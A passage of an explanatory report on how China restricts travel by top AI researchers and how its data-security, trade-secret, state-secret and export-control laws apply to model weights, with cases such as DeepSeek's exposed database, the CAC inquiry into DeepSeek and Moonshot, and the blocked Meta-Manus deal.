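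| Questioning or arrest abroad | Large | Some, if the traveller carries access keys |
| Remote copying | None | None |
| A move to a Chinese rival | None, or makes it more likely | None |
| A misconfigured server | None | None |

A travel bar obstructs recruitment abroad more than any other route. A foreign employer is paying mainly for an engineer's judgement about things like which experiments are worth running and why a training run has gone wrong. This judgement is hard to write down, and people pass it on by working together for months. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, calls it the "tacit layer" and expects it to stop moving as borders tighten.

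A travel bar only partly prevents people from passing on what they know. A foreign company could pay someone in China for advice by video call, though both sides would take a legal risk. Someone could also share a short secret by phone without leaving the country.

**Questioning and arrest** are a danger only to people who go abroad. Foreign prosecutors and border officers can't reach someone who stays in China, and a foreign intelligence service would have to take the greater risk of approaching them there. Requiring approval for travel lowers the danger by reducing the number of trips, but people still face it on every trip that officials allow.

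Copied login keys are also the only way an ordinary trip could expose a model's weights. An engineer's work laptop may hold keys to the company's internal systems, and a border officer or thief who copied them might be able to log in from another country. Instead of barring travel, a company can more easily lend travellers an empty laptop and suspend their remote access until they return.

Restrictions on families may serve a related purpose, though no official has explained them. A foreign government could pressure a researcher through a child studying abroad. An executive whose spouse and children remain in China is also more likely to return from an approved trip.

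**Remote copying** does not require anyone to travel. An intruder can work from anywhere, and an insider can upload files from a desk in Hangzhou or give a portable drive to a friend who is not barred from travelling. Song and Guan advise technology companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access, conversations and portable devices could each count as a transfer of controlled technology abroad. A passport check would not stop most of these.

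A travel bar does not stop a company from sending data abroad itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had fed users' conversations with their own models into Claude. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that Anthropic had counted 12.1 million requests from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and that the material included names, email addresses and company information. The Cyberspace Administration was reportedly investigating both developers. If Anthropic's account is right, the companies sent large numbers of user records out of China while some of their senior staff were barred from leaving.

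A travel bar does not prevent **a move to a domestic rival**. It may even encourage one, because an engineer who wants a higher salary and cannot take an American offer will look at other Chinese companies. The government would see no loss to the country, but DeepSeek would lose a secret to a competitor. If the secret is how to build a model that DeepSeek considers too dangerous to publish, the competitor could then build one and might publish it. The reported instruction to headhunters, if it was in fact given, would address this problem.

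The passport restriction that The Information reported would not have prevented DeepSeek's best-documented security failure. In January 2025, less than two months before that report, a misconfigured server exposed DeepSeek's logs to the internet, and Wiz was able to read them without anyone from either company crossing a border.

### The case for restricting travel

Encryption and access controls cannot protect what an engineer remembers. To protect that knowledge, a company can make people want to stay, threaten them with legal action if they talk, or make it hard for them to leave. Chinese officials have some reason to worry that the first two will not be enough. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society that China's wish to keep its talent at home was unsurprising because American companies were offering salaries in the tens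 or hundreds of millions of dollars.

A temporary bar can also be useful, because technical know-how goes out of date. If the value of an engineer's knowledge of unreleased work halved every six months (a figure invented for illustration), a quarter of it would remain after one year and about 6 per cent after two. General skill lasts much longer than knowledge of a particular project, but if the aim is to protect a company's lead, a delay of a year or two could achieve most of it.

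A travel bar might protect weights mainly by deterring theft. An insider who plans to copy a model and sell it may also plan to be in another country before anyone notices. That would be much harder for someone who needs permission to leave, and whose family needs it too, and they would remain within reach of Chinese courts. The threat of prosecution may become more serious, since officials were considering in July 2026 whether to make the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national-security offence, according to a Reuters report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

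Travel restrictions can deter only the people they cover, and a list based on importance may leave out those with the most useful access. Copying weights requires permission to read the files, which a system administrator may have. Tian Keyu, the ByteDance intern, probably had it too, if his former colleagues are right, and he would have been an unlikely candidate for a national list of strategic talent. A company that wanted to use travel rules against theft would start from its own record of who can read the weights, which may differ considerably from the government's list of founders and star researchers.

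Supporters also argue that other countries impose similar restrictions. Experts who spoke to Global Times pointed out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security, and that Australia has a comparable law. The comparison works fairly well for the published Chinese regulation, which concerns people who have broken a rule. It is much weaker for the lists Bloomberg described, which reportedly include people because they are important, whatever they have done.

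An approval system also has an advantage over holding passports because it gives the company advance notice of where an engineer is going and whom they plan to meet. The company can then warn the engineer about likely approaches and check what they are carrying. It is not known whether Chinese companies use approval systems this way.

### What the restrictions cost

Researchers learn a good deal from conferences, visits and informal conversations, and people who cannot travel take less part in these. When an experienced engineer talks to foreign colleagues, know-how passes in both directions, so a travel bar limits what DeepSeek can learn as well as what it might give away. DeepSeek can still read everything that foreign laboratories publish, but that does not include their tacit knowledge. Li expects students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs to find it harder to move between countries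 than elite researchers and founders, who may still have the contacts and money to do so. The reported restrictions apply directly to the elite, however, who could therefore end up with less freedom than Li assumed.

Resentment of travel restrictions could make a company less secure, because an employee who feels trapped may be easier to bribe or may turn to sabotage. ByteDance alleged that its intern was motivated by a dispute over computing resources, a much smaller grievance than losing a passport. No public evidence shows that travel restrictions have turned anyone at DeepSeek against the company. Still, a company that restricts the travel of people who can read its weights should probably monitor its internal systems more closely, and DeepSeek has not disclosed how it monitors its own.

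Bloomberg emphasises the risk that travel bars will encourage early emigration. An engineer with international ambitions who expects to need permission later may decide to leave now, before becoming important enough to be restricted. In holding on to its current senior researchers, the company then loses a future one. Fewer secrets leave with junior staff, who usually know less, but the company has fewer people to choose from for its most sensitive work. Chinese researchers abroad face a similar choice about whether to return. Walsh, who thinks China has done well at attracting them back, remarked that their returns might now be "one way journeys".

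It is too early to measure the effects of China's travel restrictions. Migration of AI talent to the United States had already fallen 89 per cent since 2017, according to The Next Web, so a further fall would be difficult to attribute to them. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the American government has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, so both countries are now making it harder for Chinese researchers to move to the United States. According to the same article, China has offered a new visa and generous grants to attract scientists from abroad, with limited success. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, the article reports, only one had gone the other way.

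*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, has argued that incentives matter more than coercion in keeping talent. Higher pay, company shares and interesting work give employees less reason to leave, and also less reason to sell a file or move to a rival in Beijing. A travel bar does little to prevent either the sale or the move. To protect weights in particular, DeepSeek would gain more from limiting the number of people who can copy them than from collecting passports.

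## What does Chinese data-security law require, and does it cover model weights?

Chinese law requires companies to protect all the data they handle, and model weights almost certainly count as data. But the basic duties are loosely worded, and a developer has to do much more only if its weights are important data or core data, the two protected grades under the Data Security Law. No authority is publicly known to have put any AI model's weights in either grade. The laws are public, but there is far less evidence of how officials apply them to AI developers. The best-documented case, an inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI reported in September 2026, concerns users' prompts.

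### Duties under the Data Security Law

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 3 defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", according to *Translation* (2021) by Stanford University's DigiChina project. Handling data includes storing it, so a company has duties for as long as it keeps a file.

Article 21 grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm it would cause if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. Government departments and regions draw up catalogues of important data. Core data relates to national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and must be managed more strictly. Data in neither category is usually called general data.

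| Article | What the company must do | Which data |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Run a security system, train staff and take technical and other necessary measures | All |
| 27 | Name the people and the management body responsible for security | Important |
| 29 | Monitor risks and fix flaws at once; after an incident, act at once, tell users and report to the authorities | All |
| 30 | Assess risks periodically and send the authorities a report | Important |
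| 31 | Follow the rules on sending data abroad | Important |

Article 27 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) sets the main protective duty. The legislature's English version requires the security system to operate "throughout the whole process". For weights, that would mean from the first training checkpoint to publication or deletion. But the article does not mention encryption, staff vetting or a limit on who can copy a file, and it leaves each company to decide which measures are necessary.

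A report under Article 30 has to describe the type and amount of important data, the risks to it and the company's response. If model weights were important data, developers would have to tell officials regularly how they protect them, which no Chinese developer has told the public in any detail. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* explains that newer rules set a procedure and deadlines for meeting this duty. Companies with only general data are encouraged, but not required, to assess their risks at least once every three years, according to GMT8 Press. That is a long interval in this industry, given that DeepSeek went from R1 to V4.1-Flash in about 20 months.

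Article 12 lets anyone report a violation to the authorities, who must keep the person's identity confidential. An employee whose company has no whistleblowing channel could therefore still report an unprotected file server, though going to the government is a much bigger step than telling a manager.

### Fines and other penalties

A company that neglects its duties under Articles 27, 29 or 30 receives a warning and an order to correct the failure, and the authorities may fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. If it refuses to comply, or if its failure has serious consequences such as a large data leak, the fine is between 500,000 and 2 million yuan (about $275,000), and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licences. The authorities can fine managers and others directly responsible up to 200,000 yuan each.

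Violating the rules on core data in a way that endangers national security carries a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan and can lead to prosecution. Under the Chinese text of Article 46, illegally sending important data abroad carries a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 10 million yuan in serious cases. DigiChina's translation gives only the first range and appears to have merged the two.

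These are small sums for a successful AI company. 2 million yuan is about 0.004 per cent of the $7 billion in DeepSeek's first funding round. Suspension would do far more harm, since it could take a company's chatbot and API offline.

### Graded protection for networks

The Data Security Law protects information, whereas the older Cybersecurity Law mainly protects the systems that hold it. Article 27 of the Data Security Law requires companies that handle data over networks to base their data protection on the Cybersecurity Law's Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS).

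The scheme has five levels, and higher levels require stricter controls. A company rates each of its systems by how much damage to that system would harm citizens, public order and national security. The police supervise the scheme. Its baseline duties include setting security policies, controlling access, keeping network logs for at least six months, and backing up and encrypting important data (Eduverse's *China — Cybersecurity Law, as amended 2025*).

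How well the scheme protects weights depends partly on how a developer rates its training cluster. A chatbot with tens of millions of users is an obvious candidate for a high rating, because a failure would affect the public. A cluster that holds unreleased weights but serves no customers might get a lower rating if the company sees theft mainly as its own commercial loss. No Chinese developer seems to have published the rating of its training systems.

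An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment added an article supporting AI development, raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad. The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan, according to Lusheng Law Firm's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* (2026). This matches the highest fines under the Data Security Law.

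China's cabinet, the State Council, set more detailed duties in the Network Data Security Management Regulation, in force since 1 January 2025. Sabio (2024) provides an English version, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*. The regulation requires providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security of their training data, but has no equivalent rule for weights. According to Bird & Bird's *An In-depth Analysis of China’s Network Data Security Regime*, companies must also fix security defects in their products and services immediately and report them to the regulator, within 24 hours if national security or the public interest is at risk.

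### A standard that mentions models

Technical standards come closer to protecting weights. In 2024 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services. Most concern harmful content, but providers should also back up their models and separate the environment where they train models from the one where models answer users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

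Tencent's isolated training zones fit this requirement well. It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek met it in early 2025, when it moved machines between serving and training. Wiping each machine and changing its network permissions at every switch might count as separation, but DeepSeek may have done neither.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators can use it when they review a service before its public launch. Because it is written for companies that offer a service, a developer that neither released a model nor offered it online could argue that the standard did not apply to that model, even though its weights might need the most protection.

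### Are weights data?

A file of model weights is a record in electronic form, so it fits the definition of data in Article 3, as do source code, passwords and training data. The definition does not require data to describe a person or an event, so weights can fit it even if they are also a technology or a product. No court or regulator seems to have ruled publicly on whether weights count as data.

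Published weights are still data, but publishing them removes most of the reason to protect them. An intruder could still replace the official copy with an altered one and harm everyone who downloaded it afterwards, so the developer's duty to protect published weights is mainly to keep the official copy intact.

The duty under Article 27 applies in full to unreleased weights. The law does not set a standard of protection, so a developer could meet this duty with defences that would stop a careless employee or an amateur attacker but not a foreign intelligence service.

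### Could they be important or core data?

The network data regulation describes important data as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, whose loss or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. A model about to be published would probably not meet this definition, because if it is harmless to release the model in three weeks, its theft today is unlikely to endanger the country.

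Open publication is evidence that officials do not treat ordinary weights as important data. Chinese developers post their weights on Hugging Face, an American site, for anyone in the world to download. If the weights were important data, each release would be an export under Article 31 and would normally need a security assessment first. No developer is known to have had a release assessed or to have been punished for skipping the assessment.

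A model whose weights are withheld could be different. If DeepSeek withheld a model because its analysis showed that criminals could use the weights to attack hospitals or power stations, that analysis would also be a strong argument that a theft could endanger public safety. It would then be the best evidence for grading the weights as important data. If the model could threaten national security, officials could even consider the weights core data.

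In practice, the grade also depends on whether an authority has identified the data as important. The regulation requires companies to identify and declare important data, but they don't need export approval for data unless an authority has told them it is important or publicly listed it as such. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which coordinates network data security, also says it does not penalise a company for failing to identify important data if no authority had told it to do so. A developer that has heard nothing from the authorities about its weights can therefore treat them as general data with little legal risk.

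Lawyers who advise companies on these rules are more cautious and expect sensitive high-technology data to qualify. China's national standard on grading data supports their view, because one factor it lists is whether data affects the country's scientific strength and international competitiveness. An advanced model's weights and training methods could both meet that description. Caution is sensible for a company planning several years ahead, since an authority could add a category to its catalogue after the company had built its systems around a lower grade.

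Outsiders may not learn of such a decision, because an authority can notify a company privately and neither has to publish the notice. The lack of any known case is good evidence that officials have not announced a general rule for weights, but weaker evidence that they have never given instructions about a particular model.

### Four stolen assets

Suppose an intruder exploits poor security at a developer in Hangzhou and copies two million users' chat logs, the API keys for its internal systems, a training corpus scraped from public websites, and the weights of a model due for release in six weeks. No authority has told the company that it holds important data.

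| Asset | Main duty | Likely regulator | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Secure them; after the theft, tell users and report it | CAC | Up to 2 million yuan, or much more under the law on personal information |
| API keys | Control access, under Article 27 and graded protection | Police and CAC | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; up to 2 million if the keys led to a large leak |
| Training corpus | Secure it, under Article 27 and the rule on AI training data | CAC | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; up to 2 million for serious consequences |
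| Unreleased weights | Secure them; report the theft | Probably CAC or the industry ministry | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; up to 2 million for serious consequences |

The figures come from the Data Security Law, but the amended Cybersecurity Law could lead to a higher fine in an extreme case. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which also covers the chat logs, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations.

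The chat logs therefore carry by far the largest potential fine, although the weights probably cost the most to produce. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run is about 20 times the 2 million yuan maximum. The law mainly addresses harm to the public and the state, whereas a company that loses its own trade secrets suffers most of the damage itself.

Telling users makes sense if chat logs are stolen, but it is hard to see whom the company would tell about stolen weights, since no customer's information has been taken. It would still have to report the theft to the authorities. A theft does not automatically lead to a fine, because the offence is failing to perform a duty. A company with strong defences could therefore lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service without being fined.

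The answers would be different for other assets. A corpus with detailed maps of military sites might contain important data, and the department responsible for maps would be involved. If an authority had graded the weights as important, the company would also have had to name a responsible official, file risk assessments and get clearance before sending a copy abroad. "Abroad" could include Hong Kong, because the usual legal phrase for "within the PRC" leaves out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a note in the translation of the Cybersecurity Law by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

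### The exposed database of January 2025

The Data Security Law, the original Cybersecurity Law and the new network data regulation were all in force when Wiz found DeepSeek's log database open without a password. The missing password looks like a clear failure to take the technical measures that Article 27 requires, and the plain-text keys make the apparent failure more serious.

DeepSeek did better under Article 29, at least at first. It closed the database within an hour of Wiz's warning, which surely counts as an immediate remedy. It is not known to have told users, and it is less clear whether it had to. Article 29 distinguishes risks, which a company must fix, from incidents, which it must also report. DeepSeek could argue that this was only a risk, because no one has shown that a criminal copied anything. But Wiz, an outside company, had read users' conversations, which many people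 would call an incident.

If DeepSeek followed the six-month rule on network logs, it should have had records of who connected to the server and could have checked whether anyone reached the database before Wiz.

DeepSeek could have faced a fine of up to 500,000 yuan for failing to secure the database. The fine could have reached 2 million yuan if officials considered the exposure a large-scale leak, which is hard to judge without a count of the users affected. Fines under the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, which still applied then, were generally lower than they are now.

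No penalty for the exposure is publicly known, but the authorities may still have acted. Article 44 lets them call a company in for talks and require changes, and it doesn't oblige them to publish the outcome.

Published enforcement has concentrated on problems other than protecting model weights. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had removed more than 14,000 illegal products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). In the announcement, which the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree reproduced, the CAC credited DeepSeek with adding software that detects anomalies as the company collects and prepares data. This could help DeepSeek spot poisoned training data, which someone has altered to make a model misbehave. The CAC also said that Z.ai had built a model to screen content and that MiniMax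 was blocking attempts to write viruses. None of the companies' measures in the announcement concerned the theft of weights.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

Two months later, the CAC was investigating a possible data leak that DeepSeek and Moonshot had allegedly caused themselves. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, citing people with knowledge of the matter. The inquiry followed a 154-page report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026.

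Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed requests to Claude from some customers who thought they were using a DeepSeek model or Kimi, then used Claude's answers to train their own models. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, mostly through accounts that appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic did not say how many of DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges began with a customer's request.

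Some of the material was extremely sensitive for China. Anthropic's examples include:

- A Moonshot user, probably connected to the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance data about one person. It came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities.
- An engineer at a large state-owned company who revealed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies while using Kimi.
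- Engineers who used DeepSeek to build a case management system for a city's police, including a tool that compared people's movements with police records.
- An employee who gave DeepSeek the full specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme.

Anthropic competes with both companies and has an obvious interest in discouraging them from copying Claude. It also saw the evidence directly, because the requests arrived on its own service. It is less able to tell who the users were, and it presents the military connection as an assessment.

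The CAC summoned all seven Chinese developers that Anthropic had named, then quickly focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in the report, according to Jing Yang, a reporter at The Information quoted in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported that CAC officials visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff to assess how serious the leak was. Sputnik was relaying Western press coverage, so its account does not independently confirm The Information's.

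The CAC's choice of targets suggests that it cared more about the data that had left China than about the copying of Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, over 12 times DeepSeek's total, but did not accuse Alibaba of relaying customers' conversations. Anthropic did accuse Xiaomi of doing so, but its account emphasised users of international services and included no Chinese military or police material.

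If the allegations are correct, the companies could have broken several rules. Sending personal information to a foreign company without telling users would raise problems under the personal information law. The surveillance and police records might be important data, in which case Article 31 would apply, with fines of up to 10 million yuan in serious cases. DeepSeek or Moonshot might reply that nobody had told them that their customers' prompts contained important data. That would be a reasonable answer to a charge of failing to identify the data in advance, since a chatbot company cannot know what millions of people will type, but a poor excuse for secretly forwarding the prompts.

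Some customers may also have been at fault. Article 40 bars contractors that build systems for government bodies from passing on government data without authorisation. The engineers working for the police may have broken that rule when they put real records into a commercial AI service, before DeepSeek relayed anything.

When Stan wrote on 22 September, the inquiry was still open, the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. No outcome seems to have become public by early December 2026.

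## When does Chinese law treat a model or a researcher's knowledge as a secret?

Unreleased weights can be a trade secret in China if the company holding them has taken reasonable steps to keep them confidential. They become a state secret only if an authority classifies them, and no private company's model is publicly known to have been classified. Separate laws control which technologies companies may export, and in October 2026 the government proposed extending them to the largest AI models. The texts of these rules are good evidence of what companies and their staff must do, but there have been too few public cases to show how officials apply them to AI developers.

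| | Trade secret | State secret | Controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Not publicly known, commercially valuable and kept confidential | A leak could harm national security or interests, and an authority has classified it | On the government's export list |
| Who decides | The company makes the claim; regulators or courts rule on it | The secrecy administration and bodies with power to classify | The commerce and science ministries |
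| Effect of publishing the weights | Protection ends | Publication would be an offence | Published weights fall outside the controls, under the October draft |

### What makes weights a trade secret

New trade secret rules from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 June 2026. The previous rules, from 1995, did not expressly cover data or algorithms, according to DLA Piper's *China strengthens trade secret protections* (2026). The new rules list data, algorithms, computer programs and code, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). Model weights are not listed but should qualify as data. IP Helpdesk (2026), a European Commission advisory service, considers AI training datasets clearly protectable too.

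To qualify as a trade secret under Chinese law, information must have commercial value and must not be generally known or easily accessible to people in the field. Its owner must also have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Failed experiments can have commercial value, so DeepSeek's unpublished trial runs could qualify.

The protective steps must suit the form and value of the secret. The regulator's examples include:

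- signing confidentiality agreements
- setting levels of access and keeping activity logs for remote work
- encrypting the secret or limiting who can reach it
- restricting copying to computers and storage devices
- making departing employees return or delete what they hold

The rules don't specify how many of these measures a company needs. A confidentiality agreement might be enough for a customer list, but a regulator could reasonably expect more for weights that cost millions of dollars to train.

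A company with poor security can lose its legal protection as well as its data. If a competitor had copied DeepSeek's logs in January 2025, it could have argued that the database had no password, so anyone in the field could easily reach it. DeepSeek could have replied that entering another company's server without permission is improper even if the server has no password, but it would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the logs secret.

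According to China Briefing, a company whose secret is stolen can complain to the regulator, sue, or seek a criminal prosecution. The regulator can't award damages, but it can order the thief to stop using the secret and impose a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $690,000) in serious cases. The complainant has to show that the suspect's information is substantially the same as the secret and that the suspect had a way to obtain it. The regulator may then find against the suspect unless there is evidence of a lawful source. This rule would help a developer whose weights turned up at a rival, because separate training runs almost never produce the same weights.

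The rules also cover thefts committed abroad that harm Chinese businesses, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws*. But Chinese officials would find it hard to collect a fine from a thief with no presence in China.

### When an engineer joins a rival

Former employees may use the general knowledge, skills and industry experience they gained at work. They may not use their former employer's trade secrets, even if they took no files. Suppose an engineer leaves one Chinese developer for another:

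| What the engineer brings | Likely position under the rules |
|---|---|
| Skill at finding out why a training run has failed | Free to use |
| Methods the old employer has published | Free to use |
| A memory of which unpublished training methods failed | Probably a trade secret |
| A checkpoint uploaded to a personal cloud account without permission | Improper acquisition, even before anyone uses it |

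The new employer can also break the rules by offering someone a job to induce them to reveal secrets, or by using information it should have known was stolen. But it has a good defence if it developed the same method independently. An engineer who remembers a method leaves no record of copying it, so the old employer might find it very hard to prove that the rival had not run the same experiments itself.

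Chinese labour law also lets employers bar senior managers, senior engineers and others with confidentiality duties from joining a competitor for up to two years, as long as they pay compensation during that time. This avoids arguments about what an engineer remembers, but it applies only to people who have signed a non-compete agreement.

### How information becomes a state secret

If commercial information is also a state secret, the trade-secret rules leave its protection to the State Secrets Law, whose latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. That law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines state secrets as matters that are vital to national security and interests, that an authority has identified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. A very dangerous model could therefore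 fall outside the definition because no authority has identified it as a state secret.

The law classifies secrets at three levels, according to whether a leak would cause harm, serious harm or extremely serious harm to the country. Secrecy normally lasts for up to 10, 20 or 30 years respectively, which is far longer than the commercial life of a language model.

The national secrecy administration, alone or with other central agencies, decides what kinds of information the state secrets law covers, and the Central Military Commission does so for military secrets. Bodies with the power to classify must keep lists of their secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). A private developer has no general power to classify its own model.

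Chinese authorities could probably classify a model as a state secret. The state secrets law applies to companies and lists science and technology among the fields it covers. In practice, the 2024 revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, so a government contract is the most likely route to classification. If the armed forces hired a company to train an open-weight model further on classified documents, the new weights could be a state secret even though anyone could download the original model.

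An authority might also classify a developer's own model because of what it could do, for example if it was exceptionally good at attacking power grids. Outsiders might never learn of the decision, as with a decision to grade weights as important data.

### Controls on people who hold state secrets

Staff in classified posts must pass vetting and sign a confidentiality undertaking. They need official approval to travel abroad, and the authorities must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. After staff leave the post, the law restricts which jobs they can take and their foreign travel for a period whose length it does not fix. Their duty to keep the secrets continues after that period ends.

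The State Secrets Law's travel rule resembles the travel approvals reported at Alibaba and DeepSeek, but it may not be their legal basis. Press accounts mention access to information that might be a state or commercial secret, but no formal classification. The rule covers people who hold classified posts, so it would not explain the reported restrictions on spouses and children. The trade-secret rules don't give employers the power to stop someone travelling.

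Classifying a model as a state secret would probably protect its weights better than trade-secret law does, because classification requires security controls before any leak or theft occurs. It would also make the model hard to sell. The law restricts connecting computers that hold state secrets to the internet, so a company could hardly offer a classified model through a public app.

### The export catalogue

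China's catalogue of controlled technologies lists some that companies may not export and others that they need a licence to export. Companies can freely export technology that is not listed. The catalogue covers moving the technology itself abroad, including by selling or licensing it, but generally not products made with it.

Before October 2026, it covered AI only in part. Jason Jia of the law firm Zhong Lun said that some technologies for analysing data and learning users' preferences could fall into the restricted categories, according to Caixin Global's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). A July 2025 revision included several other restrictions relevant to AI companies.

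On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies. The announcement by the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), invited public comments until 15 November. The draft would:

- restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026)
- restrict models trained on important data and ban the export of models trained on core data, whatever their size, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)
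- ban the export of AI technology that generates and alters malware, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, carried by ifeng.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has just over a quarter of the parameters the limit allows, yet it reportedly moved closer to the leading models in performance, so size is a poor guide to what a model can do. The headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that performance may also count.

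The proposal's registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue is in force. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it, and they must identify the recipient, destination and intended use. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics noted that in most cases control does not mean a ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

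### The review of the Manus sale

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check Meta's purchase of Manus against the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*). Manus had already moved about 40 core technical staff to Singapore (Yicai Global, *China to Look Into Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*), so the review raised the question whether a team and its know-how can count as a technology export (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*).

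The authorities never publicly answered that question. When China blocked the sale on 27 April, it used its power to review foreign investment for security risks, not the export catalogue. The decision came from an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning agency, in a one-line statement that did not name Meta (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)). Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that it was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the investment rules.

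Investment review presumably suited the government because officials did not have to prove that a listed technology had crossed the border. Enforcement was harder. The deal had closed in December, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026). Trivium China observed in *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* that neither company was in China, and that officials might need export controls, which can carry criminal liability, to send a stronger message.

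The case offers little evidence of how Chinese law treats model weights. Yicai Global reported that Manus's product relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude, so Meta was presumably buying the software around the model and the team that built that software. The October draft would apply more directly to a similar sale, because it covers advanced agents and requires registration when a foreign owner takes control of listed technology. It would be less effective against a company that had already moved its technology abroad.

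### Can a company publish a controlled model?

Weights can no longer be a trade secret once their developer publishes them. The developer's unpublished code and training data can still qualify, and so can a model that a customer makes by training the published weights further in private. If a thief posts stolen weights online, the developer can pursue the thief, but the regulator cannot make the weights secret again.

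Export control is harder to reconcile with publication, because publishing the weights makes them available in every country at once. The ministries' answer is to exclude technology that is already public from the controls and to give new open-source releases an automatic licence. They say this licence would let companies export almost as soon as they report.

For a restricted model, the commerce ministry's explanation would work out roughly as follows:

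| Way of supplying the model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not a technology export |
| Small version running on a user's device | Not a technology export |
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| Running the weights on the developer's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Installing the weights on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |

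A developer could therefore withhold a model's weights and still sell access to it worldwide. Under this scheme, publishing the weights for everyone would be easier than giving them to one foreign customer. This difference makes sense as support for open-source development, but it would not keep a dangerous model from foreign attackers, who could download the published copy.

Automatic licensing probably would not help a developer with a banned technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, said companies could apply for licences to export restricted technologies but could not export banned ones, according to an ifeng article by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. A developer presumably could not publish a model trained on core data. It is less clear whether a developer could publish a general coding model that could also write malware,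 because the ministry did not explain in its answers when such a model would count as malware technology.

The same article reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' English version says they obtained the "rights" to do so, which makes registration sound more like a permit than the Chinese wording does. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If the report is right, the new procedure did not stop either company from publishing.

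Even an automatic licence gives officials a record of each release and a procedure they could tighten later. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so.

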